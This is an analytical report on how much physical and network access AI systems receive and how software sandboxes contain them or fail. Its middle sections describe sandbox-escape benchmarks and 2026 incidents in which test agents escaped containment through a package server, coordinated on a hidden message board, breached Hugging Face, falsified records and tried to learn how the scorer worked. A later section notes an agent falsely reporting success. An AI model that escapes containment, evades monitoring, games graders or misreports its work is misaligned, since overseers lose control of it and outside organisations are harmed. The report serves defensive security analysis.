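In the best-documented laboratory case, OpenAI's GPT-5 was connected to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells by finding better proportions of cell extract, DNA and dozens of other ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report 29,527 on 480. Both report a 40% cut in cost compared with the previous record. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the fall as $698 to $422 per gram.

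GPT-5 wrote a file listing what should go into each well of a plate, and never commanded a robot arm. A fixed program checked the plate layout, the control samples and whether the volume of each reagent was permitted. Ginkgo's software then turned the file into instructions for the pipetting machines, incubators and readers. People prepared and loaded the reagents. GPT-5 often requested reagents that were not on its list, and the researchers bought and added those that were commercially available. The model could therefore design thousands of experiments, but only with reagents that people had chosen to supply.

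The experiment also tests the claim that access makes a system more useful. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 had no internet connection. Before the fourth, the researchers gave it a computer, web access, data-analysis software, the paper describing the previous record and much more detailed measurements. Cost and yield both improved sharply. The researchers improved the DNA and the cell extract at the same time, so the wider access does not explain the whole gain. They expanded the model's access to information but did not change its access to the machines.

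Anthropic's common driver for laboratory equipment gives a model more direct control. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* describes a test with Carnegie Mellon University in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 coordinated several instruments. The agent judged the quality of its first result too low and, without human intervention, ran a second experiment that met the target. It chose the equipment's next steps during the work, whereas GPT-5 had submitted complete plates and waited for the results.

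### Vehicles, drones and industrial plants

Self-driving vehicles are further along in deployment than any general-purpose robot. Alt and colleagues describe them as widely deployed with considerable success, and as the branch of physical AI with the best-established safety methods. In a typical design, learned models interpret the scene and help choose the path, while separate controllers operate the brakes and steering. These vehicles show that companies will let AI control dangerous machinery when the market is large enough. But their AI is built for driving, and their safety methods mainly aim to avoid contact, whereas a laboratory robot has to touch things to be useful.

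On a drone, a conventional flight controller keeps the aircraft level by adjusting the rotors many times a second, while an AI system may choose the route or follow a target. This division does little to limit harm if the drone carries a weapon, because the flight controller will keep it steady even when the AI system directs it toward a person. Perlo and colleagues report that developers have already built and deployed AI-controlled drones intended to kill, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat in 2025. The argument from rivalry should apply most strongly to military competition, since the consequences of falling behind can be far worse than lost sales.

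An older example from industrial control closely follows this argument. Google first used an AI system to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and human operators served as its actuators by carrying out the recommendations. The operators found this too laborious, and it slowed the work down, so by 2018 Google had let the system control the cooling directly. Google kept the other restrictions. The local control system still checked each instruction against limits that the operators had set, and the operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

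### Where people withhold access

The clearest refusal to give AI systems control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Davis had listed nuclear bombs among the machines that should run only on conventional, well-understood programs, and the two rival governments took a similar position. Their statement has no means of verification, and it does not cover AI systems that might analyse radar data or advise the person who decides. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither had announced a plan to hand over the decision. Even so, the statement is a counterexample to the idea that rivals will always grant AI whatever access might bring an advantage. A mistaken launch may lead to the destruction of the country that orders it, so making the decision slightly faster is worth very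 little.

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use one system to run production and a separate safety controller, often with its own sensors and valves, to shut the plant down if pressure or temperature goes too high. A company can let an AI system adjust production to save energy without giving it access to the safety controller. Companies have little competitive reason to abandon this arrangement, because a safety controller that rarely acts barely reduces output.

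Suppliers of robot models also set conditions, some easier to get around than others. Google DeepMind gives its action models only to selected partners, but any developer can use its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through a programming interface. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains how to connect the model to a robot's navigation and arm controls, and demonstrates this with published code on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

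Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A heavy robot that carries chemicals past people would probably fall under that ban. But the ban is a contract term, so it does not make it technically harder for a laboratory to connect the model to such a robot.

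The company's models can also detect people and are designed to stop work when someone enters the robot's area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned in early 2026 that this was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Many factories rely instead on an older safeguard, fencing off the robot. According to Alt and colleagues, most tasks in which a robot has to touch things currently require a safety fence or similar equipment. The AI may then have full use of the arm, but only where nobody can stand next to it. This makes the robot much less useful for work alongside people, so companies have a strong reason to remove the fences.

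### Legal duties on machinery and high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, one of its two main laws that bear on AI in machines, places duties on high-risk systems, such as human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Alt and colleagues think the Act covers most advanced physical AI, but they see no good technical way yet to meet several of these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will therefore not yet apply when a manufacturer sells an AI-driven robot in early 2027.

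Such a robot still has to comply with machinery law. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's hazards before they sell it. The EU adopted its replacement, the Machinery Regulation, in 2023, with a start date in January 2027. The new regulation adds requirements for safety functions that rely on machine learning. Perlo and colleagues complain that the overlap between machinery law and the AI Act creates "confusing and tangled requirements". They compared policy in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found significant gaps in all three, because existing rules for robots do not suit machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning after they are sold.

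These laws let companies connect AI systems to machines and mostly regulate how they do it. They can still weaken the competition argument by imposing the same costs on every seller in the market, as long as the rules are enforced and buyers can't import cheaper machines that don't comply. The postponement reduces this effect for now.

### How much access to give

The argument from usefulness predicted that people would connect capable AI systems to physical machines, and they have. Carmakers, warehouses and research laboratories already see a benefit, so sceptics cannot rely on people generally holding back. But the same evidence counts against the stronger claim that competition will remove every restriction. Google removed human operators from the control loop for cooling but kept the limits on what the system could set. OpenAI and Ginkgo gave GPT-5 internet access but still chose the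 reagents themselves.

Restrictions seem most likely to last when they add little time or expense to ordinary work, or when a single failure would ruin the company that removed them. A list of permitted volumes hardly slows an experiment. A fence, a low speed limit or a person who must approve every movement costs money every hour, and companies will try to do without them as models improve. Physical Intelligence's customers already treat fewer human interventions as a measure of progress. Companies are also under more pressure to remove restrictions when the harm would fall on others, which is one reason to fix some restrictions by law.

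The decision to give an AI system sensors and actuators can become harder to reverse. Alt and colleagues point out that warehouses and ports have already been rebuilt around what machines do well, and that people lose the practical knowledge to do a job after a machine takes it over. If a laboratory narrows its aisles to suit a robot and stops training technicians to handle samples, disconnecting the robot later will be expensive, even after an accident.

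The laboratory with the fetching robot therefore has options between a text-only screen and complete control of the motors. It could let the AI system choose from a list of vials and destinations, leave the driving to a conventional program, and keep the solvent store off the list. Someone would have to add each new destination by hand, but researchers would no longer have to carry routine samples themselves. If the laboratory later wanted the AI system to steer the base or move the arm directly, it could decide on each permission separately.

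## How software sandboxes isolate an AI system, and how they fail

A laboratory may decide to let its AI system choose a vial but not steer the robot. The system may still be able to steer the robot if its program can reach the motor controller over the network, so the laboratory needs a sandbox to enforce the decision.

With most AI agents, the sandbox encloses only the computer that carries out the model's commands. The model itself runs on a separate server with graphics processors. An agent that escapes the sandbox can run commands in places that its operators had put off limits, but the model usually stays on its server. Operators who notice the escape can therefore stop the agent by cutting it off from the model, unless the agent has already copied the model's files elsewhere.

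### From process permissions to air gaps

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Other programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel and the hardware an agent's commands share with everything outside the sandbox. A flaw in any shared part may let a command affect things outside it.

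| Method | What the agent's commands still share with the outside | What has to be free of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | The kernel, the disk and the machine's other programs | The kernel, the permission settings and every more powerful program within reach |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the software that starts and manages containers |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, through a much smaller set of requests | The substitute kernel and the real kernel's handling of those requests |
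| Virtual machine | The processor, the memory and the program that divides them up | That program, its simulated devices and the processor's separation of memory |
| Separate hardware | The network and the accounts that staff use to manage the machine | Firewalls, network services and management tools |
| Air gap | People, removable drives, the power supply and the room | The procedures for carrying data in and out, and shielding where covert channels matter |

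The weakest method runs the agent's commands under an account with few rights, so the kernel refuses to open files that belong to other accounts. Tools such as seccomp, which is part of Linux, go further and block whole kinds of request. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) surveys ways to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The paper says such tools have significant security value but notes that researchers were still finding holes in them.

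A container gives the commands run inside it their own view of the computer, with separate files, a separate list of running programs and a separate network address. Docker is the best-known software for making containers, and Kubernetes manages them across many machines. Programs in a container still send their requests to the same kernel that serves the host machine and the neighbouring containers. The Linux kernel accepts more than 300 kinds of request, and a mistake in how it handles one of them can expose the whole host.

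A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that answers most of these requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. An agent would usually have to defeat this program and then find a second flaw in the requests that remain. Handling requests this way slows programs that make many of them.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over the inner kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Babcock and colleagues considered virtual machines a significant improvement, though not free of bugs. They also saw a problem with graphics processors, which at the time shared memory with the host without the protections that ordinary processors have. Newer "micro-VMs", such as Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of the simulated devices, so there are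 fewer places where a flaw could occur.

Giving the agent its own computer removes the shared processor and memory. Staff will probably want to reuse that computer, so Babcock and colleagues want to prevent the AI from rewriting firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. Changes to firmware can survive when staff erase the disk and reinstall everything. An air gap also removes the network, so people have to carry data on drives, as they did at Natanz.

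*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers of AI services typically use micro-VMs or user-space kernels. Much of the open-source software for agents relies on ordinary Docker containers, which are faster and more compatible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that a container by itself is generally not a strong boundary. It recommends a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it.

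### Permitted connections, passwords and settings

The table's order of strength applies only if everything else is equal. A container with no network connection may isolate an agent better than a virtual machine that has internet access and an administrator's password.

Useful agents nearly always need some permitted connection. The laboratory's planner has to read the sample database and send destinations to the robot, and a coding agent has to install software packages. The service at the other end of each connection becomes part of the boundary. Suppose the planner's virtual machine cannot reach the internet but can ask a package server to download software. If a flaw in that server gives users too much control over its downloads, the planner may reach the internet through it, even though the hypervisor works correctly.

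An AI system that finds stored credentials, such as passwords or access keys, may not need a software flaw to escape its sandbox. If the planner's files include the technicians' password for the instrument network, the planner has the technicians' rights on that network, and its commands look the same as theirs. If many agents share one login, staff cannot tell from the login which agent did something, and they cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

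A sandbox can fail because it is misconfigured. The isolation software follows its settings correctly, but the settings are wrong, so a software update won't fix the problem. For example, an engineer in a hurry might give a container access to the host's disk to make results easier to collect, or connect a test machine to the wrong network.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries in an agent system. Four separate the agent from its users' input, its tools, other agents and the outside material it reads, and the fifth lies between its decisions and real actions. A failure at one boundary can spread to the next. For example, if the planner mistakes a sentence in a supplier's data sheet for an instruction, it may send the robot to the wrong bench. The sandbox will let the command through because the planner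 has permission to use that connection.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting another software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development. Heavy containment severely limits what developers can do with the AI. Keeping an off button within reach takes almost no effort. Developers could also stop an AI from persuading people to release it by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions, but this would make it much less useful and much harder to study.

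In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought the AI research of the day needed no more than light containment, and they did not expect developers to accept more. They thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. They called for research into the most effective measures that developers would actually use, because most earlier proposals were so burdensome that no competitive project would have adopted them.

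In their follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn that researchers may tolerate an awkward container for a while and then break something essential to its security to get around a limitation. Beyond some point, a stricter measure can make the system less secure in practice. For example, if a technician has to carry every command from the planner to the robot on a USB stick, someone will probably soon connect the two with a network cable.

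One objection to relying on an air gap is that it is hard to work with, so developers may create unintended connections. The AI might also use radio emissions from its own hardware as a covert channel to the outside. The main objection, though, is that disconnecting a computer does not protect what happens inside it. An AI under test could alter the test records, disable the monitoring or change the hardware in a way that persists into the next test. The laboratory might then connect the system to a robot because of a test result that the system had falsified.

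A 2017 paper on AI containment proposes layering different mechanisms, so that an AI has to break the inner layer before it can probe the next. Tripwires in the outer layers would shut the system down if an inner layer failed. The paper recommends more than one layer because every major virtualisation and sandboxing product it examined had had critical flaws in the previous two years. It also calls for containers to prevent experiments that run at the same time from communicating with each other, which turned out to matter a great deal in 2026.

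### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark to measure how well models break out of containers. Each of its 18 scenarios contains a known weakness that the researchers put there on purpose. Four scenarios are about the software that manages groups of containers, eight about the settings and software of individual containers, and six about the kernel.

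In every run, the researchers told the model that it was in a container and should get out. The model succeeded if it retrieved a secret text from the host's disk. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

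Security specialists rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which would take an experienced professional less than half an hour. Most of the weaknesses at these levels were wrong settings that hurried developers do leave behind. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model escaped at level 4 or 5. Across all 18 scenarios, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

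These results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once. It failed in 14 attempts, and each time the sandbox had crashed. Assuming each new model made the same 90 attempts as the earlier models, Mythos Preview succeeded about 84% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Some of the improvement came from the larger budget, because success had also risen with the budget in the first round. Limiting how long an agent may run is therefore a safeguard, though a weak one if the agent can start again.

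The benchmark measures whether models can exploit existing weaknesses when they are told to escape and nobody is watching. It does not show how often they would break out of a correctly configured, up-to-date container, and it deliberately excludes escapes from virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. Their experience building the benchmark supports this, because they found that models had escaped by four unplanned routes, including default login details in the outer virtual machine.

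A low escape rate may also reflect a model's reluctance more than its lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, little more than half GPT-5's rate, but in 92% of its failures it stopped trying before its budget ran out. That reluctance is useful if it lasts, but an operator cannot count on it because different instructions or further training may change it.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

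In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

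The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that ran JFrog's Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents first wrote a file to this server on 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it lacked, and other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server. A month later they gained administrator rights on it, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down.

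OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. They ran commands on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

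METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. Two staff members of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. These figures are estimates because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

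OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, so the message board was the kind of failure that Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to prevent. An air gap around the whole research network would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the message board. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The findings may concern different records, but both support the 2016 advice to keep logs out of an AI's reach.

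OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to the test, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Both reports attribute the problem to impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A laboratory can also give its planner an impossible task, for example by asking for a vial that someone has thrown away.

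### Configuration, software and human response

Several of OpenAI's failures came from how it configured its systems. Many workloads used the same login for the package server, so agents could leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. The server could download from the internet, so anyone who gained control of it could use it to get out of the sandbox. OpenAI had allowed downloads because some research needed packages or web pages. Babcock and colleagues describe the same trade-off between security and usability.

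Agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, for which no update existed. On 19 July, agents also escaped from a container on OpenAI's research cluster through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server without fixing this flaw, which was already weeks old. SandboxEscapeBench had tested the same class of weakness that spring.

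People had at least three opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued for weeks |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
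| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator rights on it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of accounts | By the next day, OpenAI had stopped the tests and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's report says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The clearest example is the alert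 of 27 June. The monitoring worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they considered it normal for agents to attack things during a test of attacking skill.

### Other tests that reached real organisations

In other cases the agents did not have to escape. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, told OpenAI about an incident in its tests. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access and should attack a fictional target. According to OpenAI, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to belong to a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

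Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). It disclosed the first three breaches up to about three months after they happened, and only after the Hugging Face breach had become public.

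AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the agents' instructions were incomplete. AISI's technical paper, quoted by software developer Simon Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

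AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but by then the activity had lasted up to four days, so most of the delay was in detection. Ten runs in 122 is a rate of about 8%. If that rate holds and runs are independent, a laboratory that does 30 such runs has a 92% chance of at least one incident. The chance for any one model could be much higher or lower, because the actions were so unevenly divided between the models.

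Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI responded by building new controls on when agents can use the internet and live monitoring that should block harmful activity before it reaches outside systems. A stronger hypervisor would have made no difference here or in Irregular's test, because the agents used a connection that the test environment gave them.

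### Would better engineering have been enough?

Ordinary security work would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages to a server with no route to the internet, run the agents in micro-VMs, given each workload its own login, and halted the tests in May or June until it understood what the agents were doing. None of this required new research. Marchand and colleagues likewise conclude that careful settings and timely updates deal with the weaknesses they planted in SandboxEscapeBench.

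But fixing known holes was not enough in July. OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, removed the shared login from their workloads, and brought its rebuilt package server online in the early hours of 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet through it, and they set up a new message board the same day. The people repairing the server had to close every route, while thousands of agents could search for one that remained and tell the others.

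Green evaluates other people's arguments about whether sandboxing can contain such agents. His harsh criticism of OpenAI's security team for its slow response and missing update supports the view that better engineering would have helped. But he also points out that Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents, that outside investigators are still finding traces of agent activity on public websites, and that agents were still getting out in September. If several of the best-funded AI companies make such mistakes, a small chemistry laboratory should not assume that it will avoid them.

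OpenAI concluded that no single control can be relied on and that controls must be independent of one another. Independence matters more than the number of layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three layers fails once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one administrator's password opens all three and an agent finds it once in a thousand attempts, the risk is about a thousand times greater. OpenAI's package server was a shared weakness of this kind, since it served as the message board, the way out of the sandbox and a store of stolen credentials.

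Since the breach, OpenAI has moved high-risk code into virtual machines, placed two separate network controls around them, and restricted or replaced the services they can reach. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that models write as they work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after studying their behaviour.

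Engineering can also reduce how often agents try to escape. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and instructions of its public products. But the message board began with a single note, and if the number of agents on it had fallen by the same factor, about a dozen would have remained.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on network address lookups and reached an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September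 2026) connects the pause to agents' attempts to probe US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Better engineering would very probably have prevented the July breach, and it remains the cheapest protection a laboratory can buy. But it has been much harder to argue that better engineering would be enough since September, when an agent escaped from an environment that OpenAI had just spent two months strengthening. That escape did far less damage than the one in July, and OpenAI responded within days. However, it did so by no longer using the models with tools. This sacrifices more than anything Babcock and colleagues classed as heavy containment, and no company can keep it up for long if it wants to sell what those models do.

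## What a sandbox no longer covers once the system can act physically

Suppose the laboratory's sandbox has no flaws. The planner runs on its own computer without internet access, and its only outside connection is to the robot's motor controller. The robot can still knock a flask off the bench, because the laboratory opened that connection so that the planner could move things. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratory equipment, points out that a program can stay within its software permissions while commanding an unsafe motion.

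A coding agent has permission rules for what it should do and an operating-system sandbox that limits what it can do. Wang and colleagues, who built the Thea robot system, argue that neither is available in the physical world and conclude that no sandbox contains a physical action. Taken literally, this is too strong, since Thea's own motion filter enforces a rule and a fence limits where an arm can reach. But engineers have to build such limits for each machine and room, whereas an operating system provides file permissions for every program on a computer.

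### Actions that cannot be rolled back

When an agent damages files in a virtual machine, staff can restore a saved copy. They can also let the agent work on a copy and inspect its changes before applying them to the original, but they can do neither with a beaker of acid. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, distinguishes what an agent knows and believes from the state of the world. Software can always return the agent to an earlier state by deleting later text, but it can only partly undo changes to the world. After an acid spill, for example, staff could delete the agent's record of it but would still have to clean up the acid.

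A robot can do lasting damage with its first permitted movement. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, describes the consequences of laboratory hazards as typically irreversible. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get out of their sandbox before they could break into Hugging Face. The difference is not absolute, because a robot can reverse some of its actions, for example by putting a vial back in its rack, and OpenAI could not undo the break-in by deleting its agents' virtual machines.

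An agent's success in a simulator can depend on returning to saved states, which a real robot can't do. Li and colleagues describe a test called Embodied First Exam, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots. It solved 28% of the tasks with only the robot's sensors, and 53% when it could also return to saved states any number of times. About two-thirds of the successes with saved states available came from runs that started from one, so the agent could retry a hard stage without repeating the rest. If a real robot keeps reaching for a flask it has failed to grasp, it may push the flask closer to the edge each time. The survey also cites a warning that persistent retrying can be hazardous near people.

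A robot could take more care if it recognised which steps it could not undo. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this with Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that interprets images and text. The model could barely identify irreversible states when asked directly, but a simple classifier trained on the internal features of a pretrained vision model was highly accurate. Newer models may answer better. The classifier's success also suggests that engineers could build a separate monitor to detect irreversible states.

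### Decisions with a deadline

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking a serious alert would be far too long for a robot. A vial that slips from the gripper one metre above the floor lands in about 0.45 seconds. A vision-language-action model that receives new images every half second would receive images of the fall once at most.

A decision can also become wrong while the system is still working it out. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for real-time robot safety, gives the example of an agent that sees a clear path, reasons for several seconds and starts moving after pedestrians have stepped in the way. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) explain in *AI Sandboxes* that even a correct command can destabilise a control loop if it arrives after its deadline. Each check added between the model and the motors takes time and can make such delays worse.

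Faster models are not an easy solution. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested whether models could watch a video and identify the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury. Smaller, faster models suitable for running on a robot generally scored lower than larger ones across the paper's safety tests. The tested models date from September 2025, and small models have improved since, but a designer may still have to choose between better judgement and faster judgement.

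Many tests leave out the problem of delay by freezing the scene while the model computes. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared AI systems on a low-cost robot arm and in a simulation of it. The simulation paused while the language model computed, and the real arm also held still. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 197 seconds per attempt on the real arm, compared with 38 to 59 seconds for four vision-language-action models. An arm can safely wait above a table of household objects, but not when it has to take an overheating flask off a heater.

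### Surroundings the software does not fully see

Unlike an operating system, which can list every file and running program in a virtual machine, the laboratory robot has no complete list of what is in the room. It has only its sensor data and the records people have entered. *LABSHIELD* gives transparent glassware as an example of a hazard that is hard to see. The planner may also have no information about a person kneeling behind the bench or a crack in a flask.

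It may even be wrong about what the robot has just done. Wang and colleagues tested how well Thea's evaluator judges actions from camera images, using 90 moments from recordings of three robots, divided equally between successful, failed and unfinished actions. The evaluator judged 84 correctly. In the other six, it judged an action successful when it had failed (two cases) or was not yet complete (four cases). Six errors are too few to give a precise rate, but Li and colleagues find the same tendency in other studies of learned judges. An agent that certifies its own work can make the same mistake. In a separate study cited by Li and colleagues, an agent dismantling electric-vehicle batteries failed 13 times on the harder task in one mode. In 11 of those failures, it falsely reported success, recording screws as removed that were still in place.

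This kind of error can turn a harmless failure into an accident. If the evaluator reports that the flask is on the bench while the gripper is still holding it in the air, the planner may open the gripper and drop the flask.

### The same grip on a cup and on a flask of acid

The command to close a robot's gripper to 60 millimetres is the same for a cup of water and a flask of acid. An operating system can give two files different permissions because each request identifies a file, but a motor command identifies a joint and a target position, so a sandbox cannot determine from the command what the gripper is holding. If the laboratory allows the robot to pick up cups, it has also allowed the movement that picks up the flask.

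*CAPSafe* (2026) tests for this problem. It defines 41 causes of household hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, and gives objects properties such as material, temperature and location. Changing one property can make a safe action hazardous. *GuardianBench* (2026) keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. Before anything moves, it tests the decision about whether the robot should act or refuse.

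Sometimes neither the instruction nor the picture reveals the danger. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of AI models that control robots, includes a request to clear away used glassware in the same way as before, but according to the records, one of the beakers holds a culture of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections. In another case, the robot has just knocked over a culture when someone asks it to put a tube in a rack, and the tube is standing in the spill. A check of only the latest command would miss both dangers.

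The beaker example also shows that stricter isolation can make a robot more dangerous. A laboratory might cut the planner off from the sample database so that an escaped agent could not steal or alter the data. But then the planner could not find out that the beaker was infectious. Read-only access to the relevant records would be a better compromise, although it leaves one more connection to protect.

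Measuring only whether the robot completes its task can hide these harms. For example, a robot can deliver the right vial but knock over another on the way. Li and colleagues cite a simulation study, SafeVLA-Bench, in which robot models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts.

### Sensors as a way into the sandbox

A camera is an input that the laboratory has to leave open. An air gap keeps out network traffic, but anyone who can place an object in front of the robot can change the data that reaches the planner. Jing and colleagues therefore include perception as one of the ways a robot's actions can go wrong.

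Misleading sensor input often arises without anyone intending harm. Singh and colleagues mention camera images that blur during motion and reflective materials that distort a laser scanner's readings. A change of surroundings can also affect performance. In Hickok's simulated tests, one model's success rate fell from 39% overall to 18% in scenes whose backgrounds and robot colours had not appeared in its training. Another's fell from 43% to 34%, while two others kept their overall success rates. Repainting a laboratory wall or moving the robot to another room may therefore change its behaviour, and engineers who repeat their tests only after software updates would not notice.

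A scene can also mislead a robot that perceives it correctly. If someone refills an ethanol bottle with another liquid and leaves the old label on, the planner can read the label correctly and still be wrong about the contents. Text is a particular problem because many planners use models that follow written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that misleading signs in view could change the behaviour of AI systems for drones and vehicles, including a real robotic vehicle.

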